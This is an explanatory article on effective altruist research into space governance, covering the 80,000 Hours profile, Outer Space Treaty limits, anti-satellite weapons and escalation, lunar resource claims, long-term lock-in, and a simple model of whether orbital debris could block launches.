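# Effective altruist work on space governance and the risk of conflict from expansion into space

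## Who did this work and what they mean by space governance

Space governance is the body of laws, norms and institutions that shape what states, companies and settlers do beyond Earth. Most people who work on it deal with satellites, debris, military policy and launch licences. Since about 2020, a much smaller group has asked whether human expansion into space would make humanity safer or lead to new wars, and whether rules written now could affect the outcome. The group comes out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

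A disaster that killed everyone on Earth might spare a settlement on Mars that could feed and repair itself. Spreading out therefore seems to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. But expansion could also lead to conflict. Armies already depend on satellites that their enemies could disable, no treaty settles who may own what a company digs out of the Moon, and independent settlements might become rivals. In the near term, these writers worry most about great power conflict, meaning war or serious confrontation between the most powerful states.

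Most of the people who did this work are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, which is why they study such a remote subject. Fin Moorhouse suggests in 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* that almost everyone who ever lives might live away from Earth. If so, the rules for settling space would matter to more people than any current law. This focus on the long run also makes the work hard for outsiders to judge, since much of the case for it rests on events that may be centuries off.

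### From a forum post to a small field

In January 2020 Tobias Baumann, a researcher concerned mainly with preventing suffering on a vast scale, urged other longtermists to work on space governance. Baumann meant the rules for large-scale settlement, a narrower subject than space policy as governments know it. The argument for starting early is based on distance. The nearest star is 4.3 light years away, so sending a question and receiving an answer would take at least 8.6 years, and no authority on Earth could police a colony there in any ordinary sense. Agreements might hold only if the founders built surveillance and enforcement into each colony from the start, and they would have to settle the terms before anyone left.

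Baumann put avoiding major conflict first on a list of what good governance should achieve, then tentatively suggested some schemes. Owners might hold property, but others could veto an owner's plans if enough of them judged the plans malicious. A central authority might license particular uses of a resource without giving anyone the territory. Or everyone might treat space as a commons under democratic control. Baumann distrusted the simplest arrangement, in which each party gets a share of space and does as it likes there, because nobody could stop an atrocity inside someone else's share. Baumann later grew more sceptical that large-scale settlement would happen any time soon, which makes the problem considerably less urgent but doesn't change the reasoning.

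Moorhouse, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, brought the subject to a wider audience in February 2022 with a problem profile for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. In its problem profiles, 80,000 Hours assesses whether a problem is worth devoting a career to. Moorhouse kept the case about settlement and added a nearer-term one, that attacks on satellites could push nuclear powers towards war on Earth. The addition matters because it doesn't depend on space colonies or predictions about the next century. When Moorhouse shared the profile on the movement's forum in May 2022, one reader objected that advanced AI would overtake any long-term plans for space, and Moorhouse agreed that work on AI was more exciting than work on space governance.

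In July, Bartu Kaleagasi and Gustavs Zilgalvis announced the Center for Space Governance, a nonprofit that would map the field and build on Moorhouse's profile. They thanked Moorhouse for convening the group that several of the Center's members came from. Kaleagasi had a law degree and, according to the Foresight Institute, had worked at the European Space Agency, while Zilgalvis had done research in physics. The Center has no known publications on conflict, and it is unclear whether it is still active.

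The Space Futures Initiative started around September 2022 under Madeleine Chang, Carson Ezell and Olaf Willner. They planned a research agenda, discussion groups at Harvard and MIT, and outreach to the space industry. Part of their funding came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder gave heavily to longtermist projects. FTX went bankrupt that November. Jordan Stone, who came to the subject from a doctorate in astrobiology at Imperial College London, says the loss of that funding is one reason space governance faded from effective altruist discussion. Many of the people involved moved to AI safety.

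The remaining work moved to Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Moorhouse had gone there after working at Longview Philanthropy, according to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, and Stone joined as a visiting scholar. Baumann had asked how distant colonies should live together, but the Forethought group asks what happens if AI and robots make space industry grow very fast, and who would end up ahead. Avi Parrack, a physics student at Stanford, led a Forethought report on data centres in orbit. In October 2026, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse published *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, on whether one power could stop its rivals from reaching space. In November, Forethought released a podcast on American dominance in rocket launches.

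In 2026 Stone and Chase Hamilton, a Washington lawyer with a background in space law and export controls, said they were spinning a separate organisation out of Forethought after a six-month research sprint there. They were still recruiting at the time and gave no name or launch date. Their programme includes orbital data centres, military activity beyond Earth orbit, and the use of AI on space surveillance data. Stone is leaving mostly to reach different readers. Forethought writes for people who know AI but need space explained, whereas space lawyers and officials know space but need AI explained, and also need persuading that people in the far future should count. Stone expects Forethought to do less on space from now on.

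Very few people did this work, and they know each other. Moorhouse thanked both Baumann and Kaleagasi for guidance on the profile, the Center took the profile as its starting point, and Moorhouse co-wrote the latest Forethought paper. Agreement among these sources that the subject matters is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it is closer to one line of thought than to several groups reaching the same view separately.

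### How 80,000 Hours scores the problem

80,000 Hours compares problems by scale, solvability and neglectedness. In its more formal version each of these is a ratio:

- Scale is the good done for each per cent of the problem that someone solves.
- Solvability is the share of the problem solved for each per cent added to the effort going into it.
- Neglectedness is the percentage that one more person, or one more dollar, adds to that effort.

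Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done by one more person. Few of the inputs can be measured for a problem like space governance, so in practice the scores are judgements expressed in words.

In assessing the scale of the problem, 80,000 Hours says that work on the foundations of space governance could be enormously valuable if it shapes how people govern space in the long run, and that reducing the chance of conflict between spacefaring nations has large value whether or not that happens. Moorhouse lists the chance that later events will override that long-run influence, known as washout, among the main arguments against working on the problem, and notes that constitutions rarely last anywhere near as long as a framework for space would have to.

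How neglected space governance is depends on whom one counts. Moorhouse estimated that 400 to 500 people worked on it directly, including academics, corporate strategists and officials, but that fewer than five were researching it from a longtermist perspective, perhaps adding up to no more than one person working full-time. Stone later gave higher figures for longtermists, apparently in late 2025. Lists of those in the field had 10 or 15 names, and their work added up to about three full-time equivalents. Stone was about 90% sure of knowing everyone involved.

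One recruit adds about 0.2% to a field of 450 people and 33% to a field of three, so the result depends heavily on which headcount is used. The smaller count is right for someone who wants to study how settlements light years apart might keep the peace, since hardly anyone else does. It doesn't fit work on banning weapons tests in orbit, a subject that diplomats and several established think tanks have worked on for years. Of the arguments about war, the one about weapons in orbit needs the fewest assumptions and already has the most people working on it.

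Moorhouse is most guarded about solvability. He thinks research on arms control and debris can make progress, but expects that powerful countries and companies will mostly follow their existing interests whatever it finds. One possible exception is claims to other star systems. A particular country is less likely than humanity as a whole to be around in a thousand years, so its government should care less about gains that far off, and might readily give up such a claim to show goodwill. Moorhouse admits that it is not obvious governments behave like this, and that such agreements might not last. The second doubt seems more serious, because a government that gives up a claim when it is no use has little reason to keep its word once it can reach those star systems.

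The overall rating, in the version online in May 2026, is "Sometimes recommended". 80,000 Hours says the work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knows of fewer high-impact openings here than in its top priorities, and that the path to making an important difference looks much less clear. This modest endorsement suits a few people with the right training, and 80,000 Hours does not call for a large movement.

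### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

Any new rules would have to fit with the Outer Space Treaty, which came into force in 1967 and remains the most important agreement on space governance. Two of its articles directly concern war.

Article II bars "national appropriation" of any part of space, including the Moon and planets, whether by formal claim, occupation, use or any other means. The treaty does not define national appropriation, though, and 80,000 Hours points out that it leaves open whether a company may own the ice or metal it extracts. It does require each company to have authorisation and continuing supervision from a state. The Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to close the gap over resources by describing those of the Moon as the common heritage of mankind and calling for an international regime to manage them, but no major spacefaring nation ratified it.

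Article IV bans states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, installing them on celestial bodies, or stationing them in outer space in any other way. The rules are stricter on the Moon and other celestial bodies, where states may act only for peaceful purposes and the treaty forbids military bases, tests of any type of weapon, and military manoeuvres. These stricter rules do not apply elsewhere in space, including the space around the Earth where the satellites are.

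Moorhouse's footnote on the treaty blurs the distinction by describing a prohibition on military testing or manoeuvres "of any kind" and on permanent military bases, without saying that both apply only to celestial bodies. A reader could wrongly conclude that states outlawed weapons tests in orbit more than half a century ago. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of European research institutes, cites two recent developments that Article IV treats differently. Russia is reported to be possibly preparing to place a nuclear weapon in orbit, which would break the article. The United States and the United Kingdom have publicly announced weapons in orbit, which the article permits as long as they are not weapons of mass destruction. If anything, the correct reading strengthens Moorhouse's case for new arms control, because existing law covers less than the footnote implies.

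Treaties are also only part of space governance in practice. An aerospace engineer who replied to the forum version of the profile thought that Moorhouse had paid too much attention to the United Nations and too little to the US government. The Federal Communications Commission licenses American satellites' use of radio frequencies, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches, and both can attach conditions far more detailed than all nations would be likely to agree on. The engineer also pointed to the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon that the United States drew up with its partners. The 19 countries that had signed by then accounted for 1,601 of the 1,807 objects launched in 2021. Rules that bind the countries that launch the most may matter more than rules that every country accepts, at least until a rival bloc writes its own, as China and Russia have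 begun to do for their planned lunar base.

### A problem to solve or a skill to have

In a draft described as unrefined, Stone has questioned whether space governance belongs on a list of problems. Stone compares it to international policy, which people learn and then use against problems such as pandemics, climate change or the risk of war. Knowledge of space law and space technology seems to Stone to be a similar speciality that serves other causes, so scoring it for scale and neglectedness makes about as much sense as scoring graphic design. Stone concludes that the field should build networks and train people who can help those other causes, much as effective altruists do when they build up their own movement.

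The profile counts preventing a war between great powers as part of the value of space governance, but 80,000 Hours also treats great power conflict as a problem in its own right. Anyone who adds up the value of the two will count the same war twice. Stone's view fits the satellite case well, since a diplomat working on it is trying to prevent a war on Earth and could reasonably choose another way to do that. It fits the settlement case less well, because if early rules could decide who controls other worlds, that question would not obviously belong to another cause. Stone partly concedes this, and told one critic that space also has problems of its own.

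That critic, who expected to have some say over commercial research grants in the area, wanted to go further than Stone and call space governance a background consideration for most purposes. The commenter thought it could make an interesting career but not one of the ten best things a talented person might do, and objected in particular to 80,000 Hours ranking it above global health. The commenter also argued that another policy paper would change little, because everyone in the field already knows that anti-satellite weapons are a terrible idea and states test them anyway. The claim that such weapons had been "technically banned since 1966" overstated the law, as Moorhouse's footnote also did, but the point about enforcement still holds.

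Another reader replied that space governance deserves some effort even if it isn't the best single use of it, because in many possible futures a small share of the movement's attention would do a great deal of good. The critic agreed that some people should study the subject but still disputed how high a priority it should be. Their disagreement is partly moral, because longtermists give great weight to people who may never exist, while health spending saves people who are alive now. The rest is about the factual question of whether a few researchers can change what armed states do in orbit.

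## How attacks on satellites could start a war on Earth

Armies use satellites to spot missile launches, detect nuclear explosions and watch enemy forces move. In the profile for 80,000 Hours, Moorhouse argues that an enemy could disable these satellites fairly easily, and that their owner might then blunder into a war. The argument has five steps:

1. Militaries depend on satellites to warn them of an attack.
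2. Satellites are fragile, hard to repair and usually expensive to replace.
3. Several states are developing anti-satellite weapons, which can disable a satellite from the ground, from orbit or through computer networks.
4. A country that lost its warning satellites would be much less sure whether it was under attack.
5. That uncertainty would make the country likelier to answer a seeming provocation with force.

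Moorhouse expects any such war to be between great powers, because they own most of the satellites. The profile gives no probability for any step. The evidence is much better for the first three steps than for the last two.

### From a lost satellite to a war

The early steps of this argument have support outside effective altruism. In *Securing Space* (2025), a Council on Foreign Relations task force led by a retired Space Force general and a former congresswoman concluded that the United States has more strategic assets in space than any other country and needs them to warn of a nuclear attack. The task force also found that China and Russia can now divert, disable or destroy American satellites by jamming them or hitting them with missiles.

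The consequences of losing a satellite are much less certain. Its owner could still check ground radar and other satellites, or call the other government. A country with nuclear submarines hidden at sea can also wait, because it could retaliate even after a first strike. The profile discusses none of this. Losing several warning satellites at once in a crisis would still be frightening, because anyone planning a nuclear first strike would want to destroy them beforehand. The attack would look like preparation for a first strike even if the attacker only wanted to stop the satellites from tracking conventional missiles.

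Jackson Wagner, the aerospace engineer who wanted the profile to say more about US policy, once estimated that losing GPS for a year would do about as much economic damage as the covid-19 pandemic. Wagner thought deliberate attacks on the satellites were the most likely cause, but expected such a loss to be part of something bigger, such as a great power war or a record solar storm. An attack on warning satellites would probably also come during a larger conflict, since a government has little to gain from blinding a nuclear rival in peacetime. The chain of events is therefore a more convincing account of how a limited war could turn nuclear than of how a war would begin.

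### The Soviet submarine of October 1962

Moorhouse illustrates the danger with an incident from the Cuban Missile Crisis. An American warship found a Soviet submarine sent to Cuba and dropped depth charges as warning shots to make it surface. The submarine was too deep to pick up radio traffic, and its captain thought that war might already have broken out. He ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, but a senior officer who happened to be on board overruled him. Moorhouse suggests that a country without its reconnaissance satellites could make a similar mistake.

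The details are less certain than the profile suggests. They come largely from memories that crew members shared decades later, and those accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing. Even if the story is right, his situation only partly resembles that of a government that loses a satellite. He had explosions going off around him and could not consult anyone outside the boat, while a government would have advisers, other sensors and probably more time. But the government's position could be worse in one respect, because it would suspect that someone had blinded it on purpose. The incident supports the claim that people who lack information can mistake a warning for a war, but a single case doesn't show how often a government would do so.

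Working satellites can also give false warnings. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he didn't think anyone would start a nuclear war with so few. Protecting satellites would help most if governments also had independent ways to check the satellites' warnings.

### Many cheap satellites instead of a few expensive ones

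The claim that satellites are hard to replace applies better to a few large spacecraft than to today's constellations, in which thousands of small satellites do the same job. SpaceX's Starlink, which provides internet access, made up about 60% of all satellites when the Council on Foreign Relations task force reported. Destroying one Starlink satellite achieves almost nothing, and an enemy that would have to destroy hundreds has less reason to attack. The task force wanted the United States to divide its military satellites' work among many spacecraft in the same way, harden them, and keep replacements ready to launch.

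But Starlink carries communications, and Moorhouse's argument depends on missile-warning satellites. The United States has traditionally kept a small number of these in very high orbits, and has only recently begun adding larger groups of missile-tracking satellites closer to Earth. Moorhouse's figure of more than 10,000 satellites in low orbit is therefore a poor guide to how easily an enemy could disable a country's missile warning.

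Constellations also make missiles that destroy one satellite at a time less useful, and attacks on shared software, ground stations or radio links more useful. A nuclear explosion in orbit could damage satellites over a huge area. The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan write in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (2026) that Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test in 1962, caused havoc in space and on the ground. Large constellations probably weaken the chain from attacks on satellites to war on Earth by making small attacks pointless, but a country that attacked anyway would have to do something far more drastic.

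### Weapons in orbit by late 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union began testing anti-satellite weapons in the early 1960s. China and India have since destroyed their own satellites with missiles fired from the ground. More recently the competition has moved into orbit. In September 2026 the US military disclosed that it already had weapons there, as Trevithick and Altman of the defence site TWZ reported in *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (2026).

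In October, China apparently launched a missile from Earth and tried to shoot it down with a projectile fired from a satellite. The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), which cites three people who spoke to Reuters, called this the first publicly known demonstration of its kind. Nobody has said publicly whether the projectile hit. The Pentagon confirmed that China had tested a space weapon but gave no technical details. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, responded with *Hype of alleged Chinese space weapon test* (2026), in which a military expert said Washington portrays China as a threat in order to justify its own weapons in space.

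The United States is pursuing similar technology. Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, would include interceptors in orbit to hit missiles just after launch, while they are still fairly slow and have not yet released decoys. But satellites in low orbit move at more than 7 kilometres a second, so each interceptor would pass over a launch site only briefly. *Freedom in outer space at risk*, by the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, estimates that covering even a small region continuously would take thousands of interceptors, and covering the globe would take many tens of thousands. American companies plan to test prototypes in orbit, but no such test is publicly known. Trump told reporters in December that "we test weapons in space", but did not elaborate.

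A missile interceptor is also an anti-satellite weapon. US officials see the Chinese interceptor as a threat to American spacecraft for this reason, according to Reuters' sources cited in Trevithick's *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (2026). The same reasoning applies to American interceptors. Satellites are, if anything, easier to hit than missiles because they follow predictable paths. Thousands of interceptors could threaten even a large constellation, making its size less of a protection. They would also alarm any country that relies on its missiles to deter an attack. Project Ploughshares warns that accidents, miscalculations and pre-emptive strikes become more likely as more states acquire such weapons.

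### Restricting weapons before anyone builds them

Moorhouse proposes that states agree on limits early, if possible before any of them has built or tested the weapon. In the forum version of the profile, he reasoned that agreement should be easier when few states have a technology and none has spent much on it, because fewer interests need reconciling and each state has less to lose. The limits could be binding or voluntary, and might focus on attacks against reconnaissance satellites.

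Moorhouse uses space lasers as an example of the weapons that cheaper launches could make possible. A laser on a satellite could fire at targets on the ground, or a laser on the ground could fire upwards, and either might disable a reconnaissance satellite or a nuclear missile in flight. Losing its nuclear deterrent would put a country in serious danger, so it might attack the laser's owner before the system was ready. Moorhouse traces this worry back to 1988.

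It may already be late for this approach. In the 1980s the Soviet Union planned an uncrewed platform called Polyus with a megawatt laser, according to Barentine and Venkatesan, though it never tested the platform successfully. Project Ploughshares reports that France has announced plans for laser-armed "bodyguard satellites". If the accounts of the October test are right, orbital interceptors have already been tested too, but no country has deployed as many as a missile shield would need, so a limit on numbers is still possible. Acting early is also politically difficult, because the country that expects to lead in a new weapon has the least reason to give it up.

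Moorhouse also suggests basing rules on intent rather than lists of equipment. A ban on interfering with warning satellites, for example, would apply whether the attacker used a laser, a missile or a computer virus. Until recently, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, included a similar ban. It barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other technical means that the other used to check compliance.

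80,000 Hours cites START and New START as proof that disarmament agreements can work. But New START and its protection for satellites expired in February 2026. The arms control analysts Lewis and Stein noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) that the United States and Russia had no bilateral limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits while they negotiated a replacement. The US government wants a new agreement to include China.

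Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They announced no arms control talks and set no timetable, and Putin said their statement contained no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). New START is still evidence that rivals can limit their weapons for a while, but poor evidence that such limits survive when relations worsen, when a satellite agreement would matter most.

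### Treaties, norms and American policy

When Moorhouse posted the profile on the forum, one commenter doubted its emphasis on treaties. The commenter worked at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, and had earlier worked on space policy at a think tank. They thought that the great powers seemed unlikely to agree on anything, and that cheating would be easy because so much space technology is dual-use, with both civilian and military purposes. A spacecraft that removes debris, for instance, could also remove a working satellite. The commenter preferred norms, industry standards and confidence-building measures (practical steps, such as hotlines, that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely). Many governments had already taken this approach in cyberspace, where technology changes too fast for treaties.

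The Chinese test supports the point about cheating. The satellite involved was reportedly Shiyan-33, which Chinese state media had described as an experiment on the space environment. A private company photographed it from about 50 kilometres away before and after the test, and Trevithick found no clear sign of a launcher in the pictures. An interceptor that travels only in a vacuum doesn't have to look like a missile. Novelly (2026), in *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*, reports that the tracking company LeoLabs rechecked its data and found only "minor indications" of odd behaviour, too little to establish a link to the test. Moorhouse mentions PAXSAT, a Canadian proposal for internationally run satellites to check compliance with arms control agreements. Inspectors with such satellites could see a good deal, but on this evidence they might not be able to tell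 whether a satellite was a weapon.

The UN's record also supports the commenter. China and Russia have long proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space. The United States has repeatedly blocked it, objecting that the draft provides no way to verify compliance and leaves out weapons launched from the ground. A UN working group on preventing an arms race in space spent its first session of 2025 largely on procedure and reached substance only in July, according to *Space security governance*, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). At the General Assembly that year, the United States and Israel opposed even the annual resolution on the same subject.

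Countries have made somewhat more progress on norms. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground. Other countries made the same pledge, and that December the General Assembly called on every state to join them, although China and Russia voted against. The pledge is narrow. The October test reportedly began in orbit and left no dangerous debris, so it would not have broken the pledge even if China had made it. The pledge also does not stop anyone from attacking a satellite in wartime. It protects satellites from debris, but does little to stop a country from losing its missile warning in a crisis. A space hotline would address that danger more directly, and the Council on Foreign Relations task force recommended talks with China about one.

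Wagner proposed starting with two-country treaties on anti-satellite weapons, modelled on START, that could later grow into worldwide ones. START has since expired, but Wagner looks right about the importance of Washington. The testing pledge began there, and so did much of the recent opposition at the UN. Congress may also decide whether American interceptors ever reach orbit. Waterman (2026), in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, puts the missile shield's expected cost at $1 trillion and describes partisan disputes over it. Over the next few years, a budget vote could do more than any UN resolution to keep American interceptors out of orbit, though it wouldn't limit China.

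Moorhouse had hoped for more from the UN's Summit of the Future, held in September 2024 (misdated in the profile as 2023). Governments there adopted the non-binding Pact for the Future, which calls for more work on preventing an arms race in space and for discussions on space traffic, debris and resources, but bans no weapons.

### Asteroid deflection

The profile also discusses technology that could push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth, because the same technology might push one towards Earth. Astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that developing it too early could create a far greater danger than the asteroids. Moorhouse suggests that countries could monitor deflection work jointly or require liability insurance.

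Christian Ruhl replied that an asteroid would make a poor weapon because there are cheaper ways to cause mass destruction that are also harder to detect. An attacker who could move an asteroid might still be unable to aim it, since Earth is a tiny target from the asteroid belt and the attacker would have to steer without interference. Ruhl persuaded Moorhouse, who now thinks asteroid deflection probably won't become a significant threat in the near term. The objection doesn't apply to debris removers, whose targets are close by and move in predictable orbits.

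## How a race for resources could fix who controls space

Countries might also fight over resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty bars national appropriation but leaves open whether a company may keep what it mines, so anyone who waits for agreement risks losing the best sites. In the 80,000 Hours profile, Moorhouse worries that countries and companies would take risks to get there first, and that the uncooperative habits formed in the process could last a very long time.

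The Moon's south pole is a likely place for this to start. Some peaks there are in sunlight almost all the time, which suits solar panels. Nearby craters that never get sunlight contain ice, which a base could turn into water, oxygen and rocket fuel. According to an editorial in the Taipei Times (2026), both the United States and a bloc led by China are interested in the area. Good sites are small and few, so two groups planning bases could easily choose the same one.

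### National laws and the Artemis Accords

Several countries have decided for themselves who owns resources extracted in space. The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 allows American citizens and companies to own, use and sell what they extract from the Moon or an asteroid. Congress added that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over the Moon or asteroid itself. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but no part of the ocean.

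Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017 (80,000 Hours gives the year as 2020), hoping to attract foreign space companies. The United Arab Emirates followed in 2023 with a law that also protects any company with a headquarters or subsidiary there. A mining company can therefore choose the country whose rules suit it best, and Moorhouse asks whether countries will compete to offer the loosest rules, as some already do when they register ships.

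The United States then looked for international support. In October 2020 it launched the Artemis Accords with seven partners (the updated profile wrongly says 2022). Vietnam became the 78th country to sign in October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The Accords are not legally binding. Their signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation, and agree to announce "safety zones" around their operations. These are areas where a visitor could cause harmful interference, for instance by landing close enough to blast equipment with dust. Other signatories should coordinate with the operator before entering, and the zone should end when the operation does.

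Safety zones would help prevent accidents, but Wagner, the aerospace engineer, said many people see them as a first step towards claiming territory. A temporary zone around a base that never closes would be permanent in practice, and on a narrow ridge it might cover all the valuable ground. China and Russia have not signed the Accords and plan their own International Lunar Research Station under separate rules. A Chinese crew might therefore land inside an American zone that China did not recognise.

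A war over lunar ice still seems unlikely, because nobody mines the Moon commercially and both sides have far more to lose on Earth. But the rules that governments accept for a few tonnes of ice could matter more than the ice itself, because they could later apply to collecting the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth.

### Agreeing on property before anyone gets rich

Moorhouse would like countries to agree who may own what before the most valuable resources come within reach. Requiring everyone to share everything would leave little reason to go to space, so he suggests that companies keep ordinary profits and share only windfalls above some enormous threshold, as others have proposed for AI companies. Governments may find this easiest to accept now, while none can be sure of winning.

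Wagner suggested that companies bid at auction for a licence to mine an asteroid or occupy an orbit near the Sun, then pay a continuing tax based on the winning bid. Raising the tax would slow the rush, and Wagner's example of a target was to use 0.001% of the solar system's resources each year. But no existing body could make a Chinese or American company pay the tax. A UN working group is discussing the law on space resources, but Moorhouse calls it slow moving.

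William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, proposes limits that would take effect only if needed. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he gives the example of a restriction that starts once the space economy reaches 1% the size of the Earth's. A government that thinks such growth is a fantasy would give up nothing by agreeing. MacAskill also suggests adding a clause to an ordinary new space law that would make any claim beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He thinks the clause might pass without much resistance.

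### Two ways for early choices to last

Moorhouse describes two ways, one slow and one fast, that decisions made this century could still matter in the distant future. In the slow version, people spread to self-sustaining settlements over a century or more, and founding rules shape what those settlements become. His example is the US Constitution, which has survived while the population grew more than a hundredfold, and which he thinks has kept reinforcing democracy and free speech. But few constitutions last that long, and this one also protected slavery until a civil war ended it, so durable founding rules can also preserve great wrongs.

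In the fast version, someone launches small probes that build settlements from blueprints and then copy themselves. A single burst of launches might settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle. Biological humans would stay behind, though the probes might carry digital minds. Whoever ran the launches could choose the settlements' values and leaders. Moorhouse quotes Holden Karnofsky, then head of the funder Open Philanthropy, who thought such a choice might be "stable for many billions of years". Such stability would require that the copies stay faithful to the original and that nobody conquer them later, so it is more plausible if settled regions are easy to defend.

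Lock-in can also happen without a single winner. Without any coordination, the groups keenest to expand might end up with most of space, and Moorhouse thinks this situation would be much harder for everyone else to escape than to enter.

He therefore wants humanity to spend time reflecting before it begins any project in space that it couldn't reverse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. By longtermist standards, even a small improvement in the odds of a good outcome would justify a delay like that. But somebody would have to decide when the reflection was over, and a group that launched early could take what the others had agreed to leave alone. Moorhouse admits that long delays may require more international agreement than anyone can get.

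A less demanding idea is to require uncrewed craft to respond to messages from Earth after launch. If the world agreed that a settlement should change course, people could at least tell it to. Radio waves always travel faster than the craft, although Moorhouse notes that they fade over long distances. A message to a probe ten light years away would also take 20 years to arrive if the probe kept moving away at half the speed of light, and 1,000 years at 99%. Probes that copy themselves would have to build a working receiver into every copy. And anyone who seized the transmitter might gain control of all the settlements, which is close to the outcome Moorhouse wants to avoid.

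### Stone's three stages of competition

Stone treats lock-in as a contest that one actor could win at several points. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Stone's post on the effective altruism forum, describes three:

1. On Earth, one actor takes control using the most powerful AI or machines that copy themselves.
2. In the solar system, one actor takes control of the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels in orbit around the Sun.
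3. Between the stars, one actor gets to most other star systems first.

Stone guesses that the contest on Earth settles about 70% of the long-term future and the contest for the Sun about 30%, which leaves almost nothing for the race to the stars. Someone who dominated the Sun's energy could launch interstellar craft first and stop rivals from launching theirs.

The contest for the Sun's energy would depend on a feedback loop in which a company mines asteroids, makes solar panels from the material, and uses their power to mine more. In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, 99% of the material arrives in the last 4 years of a 31-year project. Such growth favours whoever starts first. Stone estimates that after four years the first mover would have about 80 times its original area of panels, so a rival would need $40 billion to match a project that began with $500 million.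 Stone adds that all of this is currently legal, since American law lets companies keep what they mine and spacecraft already run on sunlight.

Several readers doubted that the contest for the Sun adds much. One suspected that growth on Earth could make a single actor dominant before anyone needed to go to space. Another argued that anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, where competitors would be racing to do the same and would never allow a year's head start. A further objection was that most of the technology doesn't exist and that a programme larger than Apollo would be hard to hide. Stone had put the chance that a first mover could disguise its project as asteroid mining, even briefly, at only about 20%. Stone replied that the construction times were a subjective judgement based on unpublished modelling, and was open to the possibility that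 this stage doesn't matter very much.

The 30% figure is therefore very uncertain. A head start also would not by itself give the leader control, because a slower rival would still end up with a great deal of energy unless the leader stopped it. Stone mentions lasers and missiles but says it is unclear exactly how the leader would stop a rival.

### Could debris trap everyone else on Earth?

One conceivable method is to fill the Earth's orbit with so much debris that rivals can't get through. Moorhouse tested the idea in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. His basic model has two equations:

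E[C] = nσvT

P(failure) = 1 − e^(−E[C])

E[C] is the expected number of mission-ending collisions in one launch. It depends on the number of dangerous objects per cubic metre (n), the area the rocket presents to them (σ), their speed relative to the rocket (v), and the time the rocket spends among them (T). The second equation converts E[C] into the chance of at least one collision. In the model, debris is spread evenly and a single collision ends the mission.

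Moorhouse estimates the current danger to rockets from how often debris disables satellites, which he puts at once every 1,000 to 10,000 years for each square metre of satellite. A rocket is much bigger, at about 100 square metres, but passes through the crowded region in roughly 500 seconds. He compares the rocket to someone running across a motorway and the satellite to someone driving along it for days. These figures give an E[C] of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one lost rocket in every two million launches.

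The danger rises slowly at first and then extremely fast:

| Debris compared with today | E[C] | Chance of success | Average launches per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 0.0000005 | Almost 100% | 1 |
| 10,000 times worse | 0.005 | 99.5% | 1.005 |
| 500,000 times worse | 0.25 | 78% | 1.28 |
| 20 million times worse | 10 | 0.005% | About 22,000 |

In Kessler syndrome, collisions in orbit create fragments that cause further collisions. Moorhouse thinks this is more likely than not to happen by accident within about ten years of a boom in the space industry, if operators keep ignoring disposal rules and nobody gets much better at avoiding or removing debris. Many satellites would be lost, including some that warn of missile attacks. But even in his pessimistic case, where debris is 500,000 times worse than today, getting a given number of rockets through would take only about 28%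 more launches. He concludes that an accident probably wouldn't prevent rockets from leaving Earth, although rockets destroyed on the way up would add more debris.

Moorhouse worries more about deliberate debris. Someone could set up a self-sustaining base beyond Earth and then use debris to try to stop everyone else from leaving. On his worst-case assumptions, cost alone might not prevent a country from doing this before 2040. But the preparations would be hard to hide, launch sites are easy to sabotage, and other countries could hurry their own craft out before the debris blocked them. The debris would also fall back to Earth over time, so the attacker would have to keep replacing it while the rest of the world tried to stop them. Moorhouse points out that anyone strong enough to win that fight could probably have dominated the Earth directly.

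Shielding also favours the rockets. If shields stopped nine in ten otherwise fatal hits, E[C] would fall from 10 to 1, and the average number of launches per success would fall from about 22,000 to fewer than three. The number of launches needed grows exponentially with E[C], but the protection needed grows only in proportion to it. Moorhouse thinks it more likely than not that the rockets would ultimately get through, though he isn't an expert and is unsure how well shields would withstand the worst debris. He recommends inspecting what rockets carry, which looks worthwhile even if nobody ever tries to close off space.

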